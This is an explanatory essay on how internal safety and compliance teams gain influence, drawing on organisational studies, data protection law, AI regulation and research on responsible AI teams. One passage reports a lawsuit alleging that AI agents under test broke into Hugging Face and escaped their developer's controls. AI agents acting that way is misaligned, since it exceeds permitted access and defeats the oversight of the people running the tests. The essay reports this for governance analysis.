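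A veto can work without being used, because engineers may fix faults before the review if they know the team would refuse to approve a product that had them. An observer could look for this by comparing the dates of the fixes with the date of the review. If products regularly arrive with known faults and the team approves them anyway, the veto isn't deterring anyone.

A firm can make the power easier to use by deciding in advance when it applies. The hypothetical developer could adopt a rule that delays a launch by a week if the new model manages a break-in that no previous model has. The head of the team would then be reporting a result rather than starting a dispute. Smaller powers also help, because a right to two more days of testing will cause less resentment than a right to stop the product.

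The firm could also require the team's signature before any launch. In 2002 a NASA task force proposed giving an independent safety group one of three "keys" to each flight, with NASA and its contractor holding the others. The Columbia board considered this imperfect but agreed that such a group should be able to halt preparations. NASA's experience suggests that people do sign things they have doubts about, but an evaluator who has seen 3 unexplained break-ins in 20 attempts might find it harder to certify in her own name that the model is ready than to say nothing while the product director launches it.

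## How specialists gain influence through daily work

A specialist who has to sign off on a product can vouch only for what she has seen, and much of that depends on what her colleagues choose to show her. A firm can order those colleagues to cooperate, but it can't easily check how fully they do. Researchers who have followed specialists at work, sometimes for years, argue that much of a team's ability to act comes from what its members do day to day.

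### Two groups of laboratory specialists

*To Hive or to Hold?* (Huising, 2015) compared two groups of safety specialists at a large American research university. Health physicists oversaw radioactive materials, and biosafety officers oversaw biological ones such as viruses and toxins. Both groups were responsible for keeping researchers safe and the university within the law. They trained researchers, inspected laboratories and helped researchers get the internal licence they needed to use the materials. The two groups had similar qualifications, and 71 laboratories dealt with both.

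The biosafety officers concentrated on expert work. They read research plans, set risk levels and visited each laboratory about once a year. Contractors, other university staff and the laboratories dealt with waste, supplies and spills. The health physicists did these tasks themselves for radioactive materials. They came at least every two weeks, usually unannounced, to collect waste, deliver containers and check floors and sinks for contamination. Huising calls such tasks *scut work*, meaning menial work that people with less training could do.

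Professions usually hand such work to others to protect their status. The health physicists kept it and lost some status as a result. Researchers called them a nuisance and joked about them after they left.

### How menial work led to compliance

By visiting often, the health physicists learned things that were not in any research plan. One who had worked there for 40 years could tell from the mood of a laboratory that its members were close to publishing. He then visited more often, because people under that pressure make mistakes. His colleagues knew which researchers they had to threaten and which they could just tease. The biosafety officers kept up with the science but knew much less about daily practice. When a student asked where to dispose of a needle contaminated with both blood and radioactive material, a biosafety officer gave the wrong answer.

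The visits also gave the health physicists chances to do favours. The most senior of them climbed into a vent room to change filthy exhaust filters because several laboratories would otherwise have waited days for a contractor. The group lent its own laboratory to a professor who was short of space, and he later gave them valuable information about his department.

The health physicists also corrected mistakes in private. After finding a contaminated needle in the wrong bin, one of them listened to a researcher complain about the training, told her to sort the waste again and had the whole laboratory retrained within a week. No manager heard about it. The biosafety officers found similar mistakes at annual inspections and issued formal reprimands, which angered researchers who were confused about the rules.

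Health physicists and biosafety officers both required laboratories to keep their doors closed, and researchers hated the rule. One said it would mean getting up about 40 times a day. The health physicists sympathised, and their sympathy was credible because they had to get their own carts through the same doors. They still came back to check that the doors were closed. University managers received complaints about the biosafety officers' rule and a question about which regulation required it. The officers admitted that none did and that the rule rested on their professional judgement. The university changed the policy and replaced the signs.

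The health physicists had what Huising calls *relational authority*, the capacity to get people to follow instructions willingly. It is close to organisational sanction, but sanction also includes backing from people the team never instructs, such as those who set its budget.

### When complaints began to matter

For decades the biosafety officers' distance from the laboratories did them no visible harm. Then federal environmental inspectors criticised the university for lacking a clear system for managing compliance. The university appointed new managers and departmental coordinators, who planned to make the departments responsible for routine compliance. Both groups of specialists quietly resisted by refusing to write down what they knew, but researchers now had somebody to complain to.

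Huising recorded seven complaints about the health physicists, who settled all of them inside the laboratory. Of the 13 complaints about the biosafety officers, 11 reached managers. The managers used these complaints to find out how the officers worked, made the officers write procedures and passed much of their work to the departments. The managers also asked the health physicists to take over the disposal of biological needles, which they agreed to do in return for more staff and money.

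The comparison is persuasive because the same laboratories treated two groups with similar formal powers so differently. But it covers only two groups, so something other than scut work could explain the result. For example, the committee that approved radiation work was registered with the national nuclear regulator, and researchers may have thought its rules less open to argument. Huising also measured the groups' authority rather than their effect on safety, and before the reorganisation the two approaches had produced no difference in recorded accidents.

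Both groups helped control the licences, so the study can't show how much influence a team could have gained through goodwill without formal power. It does show that formal power wasn't enough for the biosafety officers.

### Tools that other people use

Specialists in a large bank can use reports to reach managers they seldom meet. *How experts gain influence* (Mikes, Hall and Millo, 2013) compares the risk managers of two British banks, Saxon and Anglo. The two groups had the same influence on paper, but Saxon's did critical work throughout the bank, while Anglo's had little visibility outside its own areas of expertise.

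Saxon's risk managers kept looking for important problems they could apply their methods to. They then built tools, such as a quarterly risk report, to share their expertise with other departments. Business managers contributed ideas, but the risk managers controlled the design and made sure everyone could understand the findings. Anglo's risk managers did only some of these things well.

*How do risk managers become influential?* (2014), a paper by the same three researchers, draws on five years of research at two British banks. It uses "toolmaking" to mean both keeping up personal connections with decision-makers and adopting, using and reworking tools. A tool therefore adds little influence if nobody outside the risk department wants to read it, however good its calculations are.

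The invented evaluation team could apply this by publishing a quarterly chart of how often each model breaks into a practice computer network. Product managers who already used the chart for planning would immediately see the significance of a jump from 0 to 3 break-ins in 20 attempts. A product director who first saw the figure in a memo three days before launch would lack that experience.

If the team invited the product managers to help design the chart, they might reasonably object to unconfirmed results and persuade the team to leave them out. The chart would then still show zero on launch day. Saxon's risk managers avoided this risk, at least formally, by keeping control of the design.

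Two banks are too few to show how often such tools work. Influence within a bank is also a different outcome from the losses and tail risk that Ellul and Yerramilli measured, and a widely read risk report could still be wrong about the risks.

### Learning to raise an issue

Specialists exert much of their daily influence by getting busy people to notice an issue. Management researchers call this *issue selling*, a term Jane Dutton and Susan Ashford helped establish in 1993. It means influencing what others in an organisation pay attention to and how they understand it. The idea rests on the observation that no issue is important to an organisation until somebody persuades others that it is.

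MIT Sloan Management Review's *Issue Selling in the Organization* describes a 2001 study that collected accounts from 42 middle managers at a non-profit hospital. It treats issue selling as the earliest stage of change, in which people combine concerns with solutions and opportunities in ways that invite action. For a specialist team, issue selling mainly affects whether a finding reaches a decision-maker and whether that person accepts it.

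Specialists also get better at gaining influence. Jennifer Howard-Grenville's *Developing Issue-Selling Effectiveness over Time* (2007) covers six years at a high-tech manufacturer where one group wanted engineers to consider the environment when designing new manufacturing processes. How the group raised issues changed markedly over that time. Howard-Grenville attributes this to the group gradually building up assets and adjusting its approach after seeing how earlier attempts had gone.

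These two processes can reinforce each other. Suppose an environmental specialist asks for a different solvent after the engineers have finished designing a process, and they refuse because the change would take months. Next time, she raises it at the first design meeting and brings data from the previous process. If they agree and the solvent works, she has an example to show the next group of engineers and a colleague who will vouch for her. On this view, the refusals a new team receives early on don't reliably predict what it could achieve in its fifth year.

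A team may learn from experience which arguments persuade engineers, or it may just learn to stop making requests that engineers resist, even when those requests are justified.

### Official roles that still need acceptance

Ethics and compliance officers may still need to persuade their co-workers, even though their employer created the role to make sure that staff behave ethically and lawfully. In *Legitimating the legitimate* (2014), Linda Treviño and colleagues found that most of the officers they studied had been brought in to help their organisations answer doubts from outside, yet faced serious doubts from co-workers about their own legitimacy.

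This fits Meyer and Rowan's theory, since an appointment made to satisfy outsiders does not address a need that the sales department raised. Niki den Nieuwenboer, one of the study's researchers, says in the University of Kansas's *Ethics and compliance officers face challenges to their legitimacy, study finds* (2017) that society sees business as rational and focused on profit. Some managers therefore find ethical questions harder to discuss and easier to ignore.

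Officers also struggle to prove their worth with numbers, because their results are harder to interpret than a rise in sales. If more employees call the ethics hotline, they may trust the programme more, or misconduct may be increasing.

Even an officer whom everyone considers legitimate may be unwelcome. In *Growth Through Ethical Role Identity Work*, den Nieuwenboer, Treviño and colleagues found that when an officer imposes ethical expectations on colleagues, they see her as threatening and she feels threatened in return. An officer who responds by keeping her distance will hear less about what is going on, as the biosafety officers did.

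### Developers who think the subject is not theirs

Some colleagues don't think the specialist's subject applies to them, though they are neither hostile nor confused. Nahar, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model*, studied this problem in responsible AI (RAI), the effort to prevent unfair or harmful effects of AI systems. They first spent about 22 hours observing a technology organisation whose governance team had written templates and training materials and personally coached data scientists.

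The coaching had little effect. Staff mentioned responsible AI only once, in passing, at the project meetings the governance team attended. One project team filled in the templates afterwards, only to show clients it had complied. A data scientist who was asked about possible concerns immediately replied that the project had none.

This is consistent with Huising, even though the governance team was present and helpful. The team was helping the data scientists with its own paperwork, whereas the health physicists in Huising's study had also fixed things that the researchers wanted fixed.

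Nahar and colleagues suspected that familiar news reports about race and gender bias had convinced developers that bias was a problem in other people's products. So they built a system that writes "sticky stories", short fictional accounts of harm designed to be concrete, severe, surprising, diverse and relevant to the reader's own project. In one, maintenance software keeps postponing repairs to a building's accessibility lift because few people use it, and the lift eventually traps the only employee who depends on it.

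The system starts from a description of the developer's product. A language model lists people the product could affect, including some that developers tend to forget, such as film producers for a film recommender. It pairs them with types of harm and drafts a story for each pair. It then rewrites the drafts to make them less predictable, groups similar ones and samples from the smallest groups to avoid repetition. After further rounds that add detail and severity, it selects the two most severe stories.

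Before testing the stories' effect on people, the researchers had human and AI reviewers compare them with stories from a single simple prompt. The reviewers rated 99% of the sticky stories as severe, against 68% of the ordinary ones, and 78% as surprising, against 35%.

In the second test, 29 practitioners, most of whom had no prior commitment to responsible AI, looked for possible harms from AI systems. Those who saw sticky stories spent ten times as long on the task as those who saw ordinary ones. They also identified five times as many new categories of harm and 3.5 times as many subcategories, and reflected more deeply on their own assumptions.

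These effects on attention are large, but attention during a study requires very little of an employer. The researchers acknowledge that immediate responses may not indicate lasting change, which could take years to observe. One participant proposed filtering harmful comments out of training data and said he would be motivated to do it because it seemed "pretty painless to deploy". It is unknown how he would have responded to a proposal that was harder to deploy.

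The method also favours severity over likelihood. A story about an extreme but improbable harm might make a developer think harder the first time. If the team kept telling such stories and the harms didn't occur, developers could start to discount its warnings, including the well-founded ones.

### When goodwill changes the advice

The objection to all these methods is that a team that depends on goodwill may soften its advice to keep it. Mikes's *Risk Management at Crunch Time* asks whether chief risk officers are "compliance champions" or "business partners", and notes that governance guidelines recommend the partner role even as regulators demand more compliance work. A partner has more to lose from an unwelcome report. AI ethics staff are especially exposed to this pressure because they often have little besides goodwill to rely on.

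Even a courageous team may soften its advice. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the team can press one request this month. A small fix is worth 2 and has a 90% chance of acceptance, so it is worth 1.8 on average. Postponing a launch is worth 50 but has only a 10% chance of acceptance, so it is worth 5 on average. If a refusal to postpone would also sour relations and lose the team 4 in later cooperation, that average falls to 1.4, and the small fix is the better choice.

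A formal right that raised the chance of postponing the launch to 50% would lift its average value to 23. Years of favours might also raise that chance, as supporters of everyday influence would expect. None of the studies above tested this on a decision as costly as postponing a launch. In one of Huising's cases, a health physicist got laboratories to stop radioactive work for two days before a move, but he offered to pack and move their radioactive material in return.

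Goodwill can also hide problems. One health physicist explained that if you fix what you find in a laboratory, "no one complains, there is no record". Handling problems this way preserves trust. But if the training was confusing, other laboratories were probably making the same mistake with their needles, and a manager without records couldn't see the pattern. The complaints about the biosafety officers at least produced written procedures that everyone could consult.

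The same charm can protect a bad rule. Researchers argued that opening doors while carrying chemicals made spills more likely. They may have been wrong, but the university examined the argument only for the biosafety officers' rule, which nobody liked enough to tolerate.

Goodwill also belongs partly to individuals. The professor who had borrowed the laboratory eventually retired, and new students with no respect for the health physicists kept arriving. The health physicists told each other what they knew about each laboratory, so the group could survive the loss of one member, but they didn't write it down. If they had all left at once, the university would have lost most of that knowledge.

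Influence that depends on relationships can be lost in a reorganisation, but in Huising's case the reorganisation strengthened the group that had relied on them. The new managers changed the rules around the laboratories but left the same researchers working in them. By contrast, a company that moves its engineers to different products can quickly separate a safety team from the people who trust it.

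### Matching the kind of influence to the decision

Specialists with formal powers also need their colleagues to cooperate. The biosafety officers could write a rule about doors, but they couldn't watch 71 doors all day. Engineers at the invented hospital-software firm bypassed a privacy reviewer who could refuse any request. A veto over launches is harder to evade, but it helps only if somebody tells its holder about the fault.

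Everyday influence therefore suits work made up of many small acts that nobody can supervise, such as closing a door, keeping a test log or mentioning an odd result. A decision right is more useful for a single, visible and expensive decision that a few people make under pressure to go ahead. Goodwill may still help there, but the people who owe the team favours may not be the ones deciding; an engineer who is grateful to an evaluator, for example, may have no say over the launch date.

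Huising thinks the relative status of the two groups also matters. University researchers ranked above the safety specialists and could make their jobs difficult, whereas lower-status colleagues may comply because of the specialists' expertise alone. Product engineers who bring in a company's income are probably more like the researchers. Specialists may also be unable to take on scut work where another occupation already does it.

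Gaining influence this way also takes time. The university paid for enough health physicists to visit well over 100 laboratories, while a team of six with ten working days to test a model has few hours left for favours. Such a team might do better to maintain one tool that engineers use every week, such as the scripts that run their routine tests. An evaluator who fixes those scripts in March could hear about a model's new ability in April, when changing the model is still fairly easy. If she first sees the ability on day 9 of a 14-day test period, she will probably need the right to delay the launch.

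## Legal duties that give internal teams standing

A firm that gives its safety team the right to delay a launch can later take that right away, but it can't remove a duty set by law. An evaluator who asks for another week on her own judgement depends on the product director's goodwill. If a statute supports her request, she can tell the director what legal consequences the firm might face for refusing.

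Outside rules can also require the firm to give these teams staff and access, protect employees who object, or produce a record that a regulator or auditor can read later. Few rules do all of this, and the ones below mostly leave the final decision to management.

### Europe's data protection officers

A data protection officer advises an organisation on privacy law and checks whether it complies. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires nearly every public authority to have one, along with any organisation whose core business involves monitoring people on a large scale or handling a lot of sensitive data, such as health records.

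*Article 38 Position of the data protection officer* requires the employer to involve this officer "properly and in a timely manner" in everything that concerns personal data, and to give her the resources she needs and access to the data. The employer may not instruct her on how to do the job, or dismiss or penalise her for doing it. She reports directly to the highest level of management. She may have other duties if they don't create a conflict of interest.

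If the privacy reviewer at the invented hospital-software firm had been its data protection officer, the firm would have broken the law under these rules when its engineers kept 28 of 30 features from her, and she could have reported this to the chief executive in person.

A firm that breaks these rules risks a fine of up to €10 million or 2% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a firm with a turnover of €1 billion, the maximum is €20 million. Suppose that firm could save €150,000 a year by refusing to hire an assistant for the officer. The expected fine would exceed the saving if the yearly chance of the maximum fine were above 0.75%. If the likely fine were only €200,000, the chance would have to be above 75%. The officer's bargaining power therefore depends heavily on how often regulators impose fines and how large they are.

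Article 38 doesn't require anyone to follow the officer's advice. European guidelines recommend that an organisation record its reasons for rejecting the advice, which at least makes the refusal visible.

### What the officers have in practice

Twenty-five data protection regulators investigated the position of data protection officers in 2023. They received 17,490 completed questionnaires, 15,108 from organisations and 2,382 from officers. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings such regulators together, published the results in *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action, Designation and Position of Data Protection Officers* (2024).

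| Duty | Step it mainly strengthens | What respondents reported |
|---|---|---|
| Involve the officer in good time | Making the finding | In the median country, 70% had the officer monitor assessments of risky data uses |
| Provide enough resources | Making the finding | In the median country, 46% of officers worked full time |
| Don't dismiss or penalise her for doing the job | Reporting it | Between 0% and 4.35% reported that this had happened, depending on the country |
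| Let her report to top management | Reaching someone who can decide | In four countries, at least 30% said nobody expected her to |

A part-time officer is legal and may be enough for a small organisation, so the second figure does not measure lawbreaking. But many regulators reported a shortage of resources, especially staff. The low figure for punishment is only partly reassuring, because employers gave most of the answers and the figure would also be low if officers avoided trouble by never objecting. One regulator warned that an officer without her own budget may hesitate to criticise for fear of cuts. The Columbia board found the same kind of dependence at NASA.

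The officer can also be too close to top management. In seven countries, more than 20% of respondents said the officer was part of it. An officer in that position can raise concerns with the people in charge at any time, but she may be checking her own decisions. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a conflict of interest may exist if the officer's other role involves deciding why and how the organisation uses personal data.

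Ten regulators were broadly satisfied with what they found, while four judged awareness and compliance to be low. The law firm A&O Shearman adds, in *European Data Protection Board adopts report on Data Protection Officers*, that a majority of officers said they could act independently. Four regulators reported that organisations generally follow the officer's advice. As with the invented reviewer's forty accepted recommendations, it is unclear whether any of that advice was expensive to follow.

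The survey shows what officers have, but it can't show how much of that is due to Article 38 because it had no comparison group of similar organisations without the legal duties.

### A question American prosecutors ask

US prosecutors investigating a company consider whether its compliance programme is "adequately resourced and empowered to function effectively", a question in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024). The department introduced this wording in June 2020, replacing a question about whether the company had implemented the programme effectively, according to Mayer Brown's *Quick Compliance Takeaways from DOJ's Recent Guidance Updates* (2020).

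A compliance officer can use the new wording to argue for resources with the finance department. If she emails a request for two more investigators and the firm refuses, that email may later be evidence that the programme was under-resourced. More resources mainly help the team make findings, while the word "empowered" is relevant to whether anyone accepts them.

The guidance matters only if prosecutors investigate, and an executive who thinks an investigation is unlikely can ignore it. It also concerns crimes, so it gives little help to an evaluator worried about a model that is dangerous but legal to launch.

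### The European code for AI developers

The EU's AI Act imposes binding duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. The European Commission describes the code of practice as a voluntary way for developers to show that they are meeting those duties. A developer that doesn't sign still has to comply with the Act. The Act allows the Commission to fine these developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and scheduled that power to begin in August 2026.

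The code's commitment to provide staff, money, information and computing helps a team make findings, and its commitment to assign responsibility for each risk helps those findings reach someone who can decide what to do about them. The *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) also lists signs of a healthy risk culture that bear directly on whether staff feel able to act. These include staff saying in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns, and the absence of retaliation against workers who take information about serious risks to the authorities.

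The provision most likely to help at the acceptance step requires developers to set their risk criteria in advance. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers choose the level of risk they consider acceptable but can't loosen their criteria just before a launch. They are supposed to release a model only when every systemic risk is at an acceptable level. If the invented developer had listed a new, unexplained ability to break into networks as unacceptable, the product director would have had to break the firm's own criterion to launch on day 14.

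A developer can still choose criteria so loose that no plausible result would breach them. The evaluation team therefore needs to be involved when the developer writes the criteria, which may be months before there is a model to test.

### California's protection for employees who report

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its heaviest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, as La Nación's *Artificial Intelligence Act* reports. These companies must publish a safety framework and follow it. If they change it substantially, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

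This makes a promise in the framework a legal duty. If the hypothetical developer were covered, a director who launched a major model without the assessment its framework requires would be breaking the law. Launching after reading the team's memo would probably be legal, because the framework promised only an assessment and the team had made one.

The penalty is at most $1 million per violation. A company with $500 million in annual revenue, the minimum to count as large, takes in that much in about 18 hours. Bad publicity or an investor lawsuit could cost much more, so the fine may deter companies less than those risks do.

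SB 53 also prohibits retaliation against certain employees who report a serious danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or people inside the firm with authority over the matter. The protection covers employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. That includes an evaluator but may not include a product engineer who finds the same fault. Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

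The danger must also be catastrophic, such as the risk of a model contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage. An evaluator needs only reasonable cause to believe that such a danger exists, but 3 unexplained break-ins into a practice network might not be enough, so she would be taking a legal risk by reporting them when her warning was most useful.

Where the protection does apply, it helps with the reporting step. In the earlier model, a law that halved the employee's expected loss would lower the chance of success she needs for speaking up to be worthwhile from 10% to 5%.

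Large developers must also let these employees report anonymously inside the firm, and must pass the reports to officers and directors at least once a quarter. This addresses the risk that a manager will withhold a concern. But a quarter is much longer than 14 days, so the directors could first hear of a danger weeks after the model went on sale.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the approach as trusting companies to design their own safety practices while giving government bodies the means to check their claims. It recommends that California improve its ability to evaluate models and make sure it gets enough information about serious incidents. Until the state can check companies' claims, a team that cites SB 53 is relying partly on its director's fear of an inspection that may not happen.

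### Audits in Illinois and an accord in Washington

New York and Illinois have passed laws similar to California's, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three. The Illinois law, SB 315, also requires annual audits from 2028. Audits mostly help with the final two steps, carrying out a change and making it last. For example, a director may agree in March to give evaluators access to the test logs and forget by September, but will have to explain the lapse if an auditor asks about it every year.

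Nobody yet knows how well the Illinois audits will work. That will depend largely on what the auditors are allowed to see and who pays them. An AI auditor that hopes for other business from a developer would invite the same complaint about independence that Paul Moore made about KPMG at HBOS.

In September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press (2026) reports in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. Such a committee could bring findings to people able to act on them, and an auditor could check that changes last.

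The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. *'Robust Internal Control'* (NDTV Profit, 2026) reports that Trump called it "morally binding". A safety team can gain some influence by reminding its chief executive that he signed it, but he can still decide that the quarter's launches matter more.

Public promises can also acquire legal force through laws far older than SB 53. In November 2026 California's attorney general sued OpenAI under the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws over a July attack in which AI agents the company was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public its tests were under strict control while it ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped.

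According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI says the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified. The allegations are unproven, but if the claim about assurances succeeds, safety teams elsewhere will be able to warn executives that a reassuring statement can create legal liability when the team's own reports contradict it.

### Federal attempts to displace state law

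A law gives an internal team less standing if it may soon disappear. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a draft statement that federal rules override conflicting state AI laws. None of these measures is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) points out.

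Congress could limit what states require of AI developers. A draft bill from the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed overriding state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The two introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. As introduced, it would bar states from imposing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting, the subjects on which states have been legislating, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

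After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Trahan proposed making the bill a minimum standard that would leave stricter state laws in place. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that she may proceed without Obernolte, who had not agreed to the changes. At the start of December 2026, Congress had passed no law displacing SB 53 or SB 315. The technology industry still wants one national standard, and a developer that expects one has a reason to delay hiring staff for the Illinois audits.

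### Whether the law produces only paperwork

Enforcement of the rules on data protection officers gives some support to sceptics who expect these legal duties to produce only symbolic compliance, with firms appointing officers and filing reports while they carry on as before. Slovenia's regulator found about 520 public bodies that had failed to notify it of their officers, and the matter ended when they sent in the details. The French regulator ordered 22 municipalities to appoint an officer, and several Italian decisions concerned missing appointments or contact details. A regulator can check for all of these failures from a register without learning whether anyone listens to the officer.

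Belgium's regulator went further in eight decisions between 2020 and 2023, which covered matters such as officers' independence, the support they received and their access to top management. Poland's regulator fined an organisation whose failings included not involving its officer in its use of data. So regulators can enforce the parts of Article 38 that matter most to an officer's influence, but they have to investigate first.

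Paperwork also takes time from the people the law is meant to help. The hypothetical team of six has 60 person-days for testing before a launch. If a new reporting duty takes 12 of them, the team loses a fifth of its testing time unless the firm hires someone. A duty to report is therefore much more useful when the law also requires the firm to provide resources, as Article 38 does.

Requiring people to record their reasons can change their decisions. Suppose a law made the product director sign a statement of his reasons whenever he launched a model with an unexplained dangerous result. He might rather give the team the week than sign a statement that said "we had a fixed launch date". But he might also ask the team to phone him next time instead of writing a memo. Executives at Intel allegedly learnt from their compliance programme to avoid written records in a similar way, so a rule about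 records probably also has to protect the people who write them.

Even perfect records wouldn't show whether the product had become safer. Incident reports help with this because they track harm or near misses instead of procedures. If a developer files every document but keeps having the same incident, honest incident reports will show the problem.

### The case for internal audit

Jonas Schuett, who studies the governance of AI companies, proposes internal audit as a remedy in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* (2024). Internal auditors are employees who check whether a company's risk management works. They are independent of senior management and report to the board, usually through its audit committee. At many large companies, the managers of a product handle its risks, specialists advise and monitor those managers, and internal auditors examine the work of both.

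At the invented developer, the auditors would ask how long the evaluators had each model, what they reported and what the director did about it. They wouldn't test models themselves. Schuett argues that an internal audit function could identify ineffective practices, give the board a more accurate picture of the risks and serve as a contact point for whistleblowers. It would mainly help findings reach people who can make decisions, and help changes last. The European code similarly suggests a head of internal audit as one of the people who could give the board assurance about how the company manages risk.

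Schuett acknowledges that internal audit adds friction, that senior managers can capture it, and that its value depends on whether the auditors can recognise bad practices. Recognising them is hard at an AI developer, where testing methods change quickly and few people understand them. The board's expertise also matters, as Ellul and Yerramilli's study of banks suggested, because directors can do little with even an excellent audit report if they don't understand it.

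An internal audit would be too slow to get the invented team its extra week. But an auditor who reviewed the last five launches might find that the team had never had a model for more than 14 days, and that the director had twice launched with a dangerous result unexplained. The evaluators may have complained about each launch separately and seemed impatient every time. After seeing the findings on all five launches, the board could order that the evaluators get the next model 28 days before launch.

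## What studies of responsible AI and red-teaming teams have found

Few researchers can see the records an internal auditor would use, so most of what they know about specialist teams at AI companies comes from talking to the teams' members. Much of this research is about responsible AI, and a smaller part is about *red teaming*, in which testers try to make a model misbehave.

### A review of 161 papers

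*What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* is a literature review by nine authors, five of them at Microsoft Research. They started from 45 papers they already knew, searched databases for terms such as "fairness", "safety" and "red teaming", and followed citations in both directions. They included only peer-reviewed papers dated between 2018 and August 2025 that drew on interviews, surveys or other direct study of people who work on AI in industry. They excluded studies of general software work and papers that only presented a tool.

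The 120 or more papers that describe this work as ranking below other AI development report similar consequences. Teams are short of people because managers who control hiring tend to put new staff into product and model development. Teams often have to fit their checks into a timetable and budget the product group has already set. Senior managers frequently resist requests that would cost money or delay a launch. Some practitioners said colleagues avoided the work for these reasons and chose projects with more resources.

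Start-ups do worse than large companies. Staff at start-ups understand why they should check a model for bias, but the pressure to survive leaves them little time to do it. The start-up where Jarvers worked did have a governance officer, but its leaders would allow only 90 minutes for a workshop.

Regulation helps practitioners win investment, especially at companies that already have a legal or compliance department and are used to paying for one. Even before a law is in force, the prospect of scrutiny has led companies to write policies, create positions and set money aside. Customer requests also help, and in two of the studies they led to more support for work on explaining a model's decisions.

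Practitioners also argued that responsible AI is profitable in the long run, but many warned that this argument tends to produce only superficial compliance. A team that has justified its work by its profitability has little basis for defending a safeguard that would lose money.

### What has improved

In studies from before 2023, responsible AI work was mostly improvised by a few committed individuals. More recent studies describe engineers, designers and policy analysts whose job it is. Some companies now routinely test for unfair results, and some count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets. Leading firms have also set up steering committees and oversight boards.

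Comparing early papers with later ones is a weak way to measure progress, because the researchers interviewed different people. Vaast avoided this problem by interviewing the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. The practitioners thought people had come to treat AI ethics as more important.

However, it is easier for a company to take ethics seriously than to let it delay a launch. Algorithm review boards are still rare, and existing ones often lack clear authority or resources. Companies seem to have made more progress in assigning ethics work than in giving anyone the right to act on its results.

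More than 120 papers also report that practitioners, including those whose job is responsible AI, often lack the expertise for it, which is a separate problem from lacking authority. In a 2022 study by Deng and colleagues, some participants tried to remove a model's bias by deleting people's sex from the data. This often fails because a model can infer sex from other details. The power to veto a product wouldn't help a team that makes this mistake, and might lead it to approve an unfair product with more confidence.

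### Volunteers in 2019

For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2021), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people from 19 organisations about what helped and what blocked responsible AI work. Twenty-one of the interviewees were in the United States. The interviews took place in late 2019, so some of the findings are now out of date. Eleven of the 26 did responsible AI work as volunteers, outside their official jobs, and 14 worked on it alone.

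Most of the organisations acted only under outside pressure. Some practitioners got managers' attention by asking in meetings what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. In several cases, volunteers investigated possible bias in a model about to be released, and the company created a full-time team only because of their results. These volunteers had influence before they had a mandate, like the engineer at the hypothetical hospital-software firm whose colleagues listened to her on privacy.

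Companies judged staff on revenue, clicks or new users, which are poor measures of whether a product is fair. Volunteers therefore struggled to get credit for responsible AI work in their performance reviews, and some risked their promotion by doing it.

Interviewees said it helped to have a route for taking problems to management and a process that held product teams to their promises. Most of those with official roles also liked being free to shape their own job. This freedom lets a specialist take up whatever is urgent, but it also lets a product manager reply that the matter is outside the specialist's role. At one organisation, colleagues responded to a new concern by asking whose job it was.

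Rakova and colleagues then ran a workshop at a machine learning conference, where 13 small groups discussed an imaginary AI company. Several groups wanted people at many levels, from individual employees to board members, to have a veto that nobody could overrule. The participants had chosen to attend because they cared about responsible AI, so their answers show what supporters of the work wanted, but nobody tested whether such a veto would succeed.

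If 200 employees could each veto a launch, and each had an independent 1% chance of wrongly blocking it, at least one would block it 87% of the time. A company would probably respond by making the veto hard to use.

### Ethics staff who could not require a review

Three years later, many large companies had official ethics staff. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people. Of these, 21 had worked on responsible AI, mostly at companies with between 6,000 and several hundred thousand employees. The researchers also spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars in 2022.

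Product teams were generally friendly, and one interviewee who had worked in ethics roles at several companies said everybody told her they were happy to help. But the teams often didn't carry out what the ethics staff recommended. *Ethics Teams in Tech Are Stymied by Lack of Support* (2023), an account of the research from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, reports that some product teams declined to work with the ethics staff, who had no authority to require a review. Others asked for advice so close to a launch that only a few of the necessary fixes were possible.

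In some cases the ethics team asked to delay a launch and the manager in charge refused. The refusal shows that the team's lack of power was real, at least for that request. The accounts don't show how often this happened or whether each fix was worth the delay.

Ali and colleagues identify three barriers. Companies organised work around launches, rewarded measurable results, and frequently reorganised teams. After a reorganisation, ethics staff lost track of who knew what and had to build new relationships. The health physicists in Huising's study did not face this problem, because their university's reorganisation left the researchers in place.

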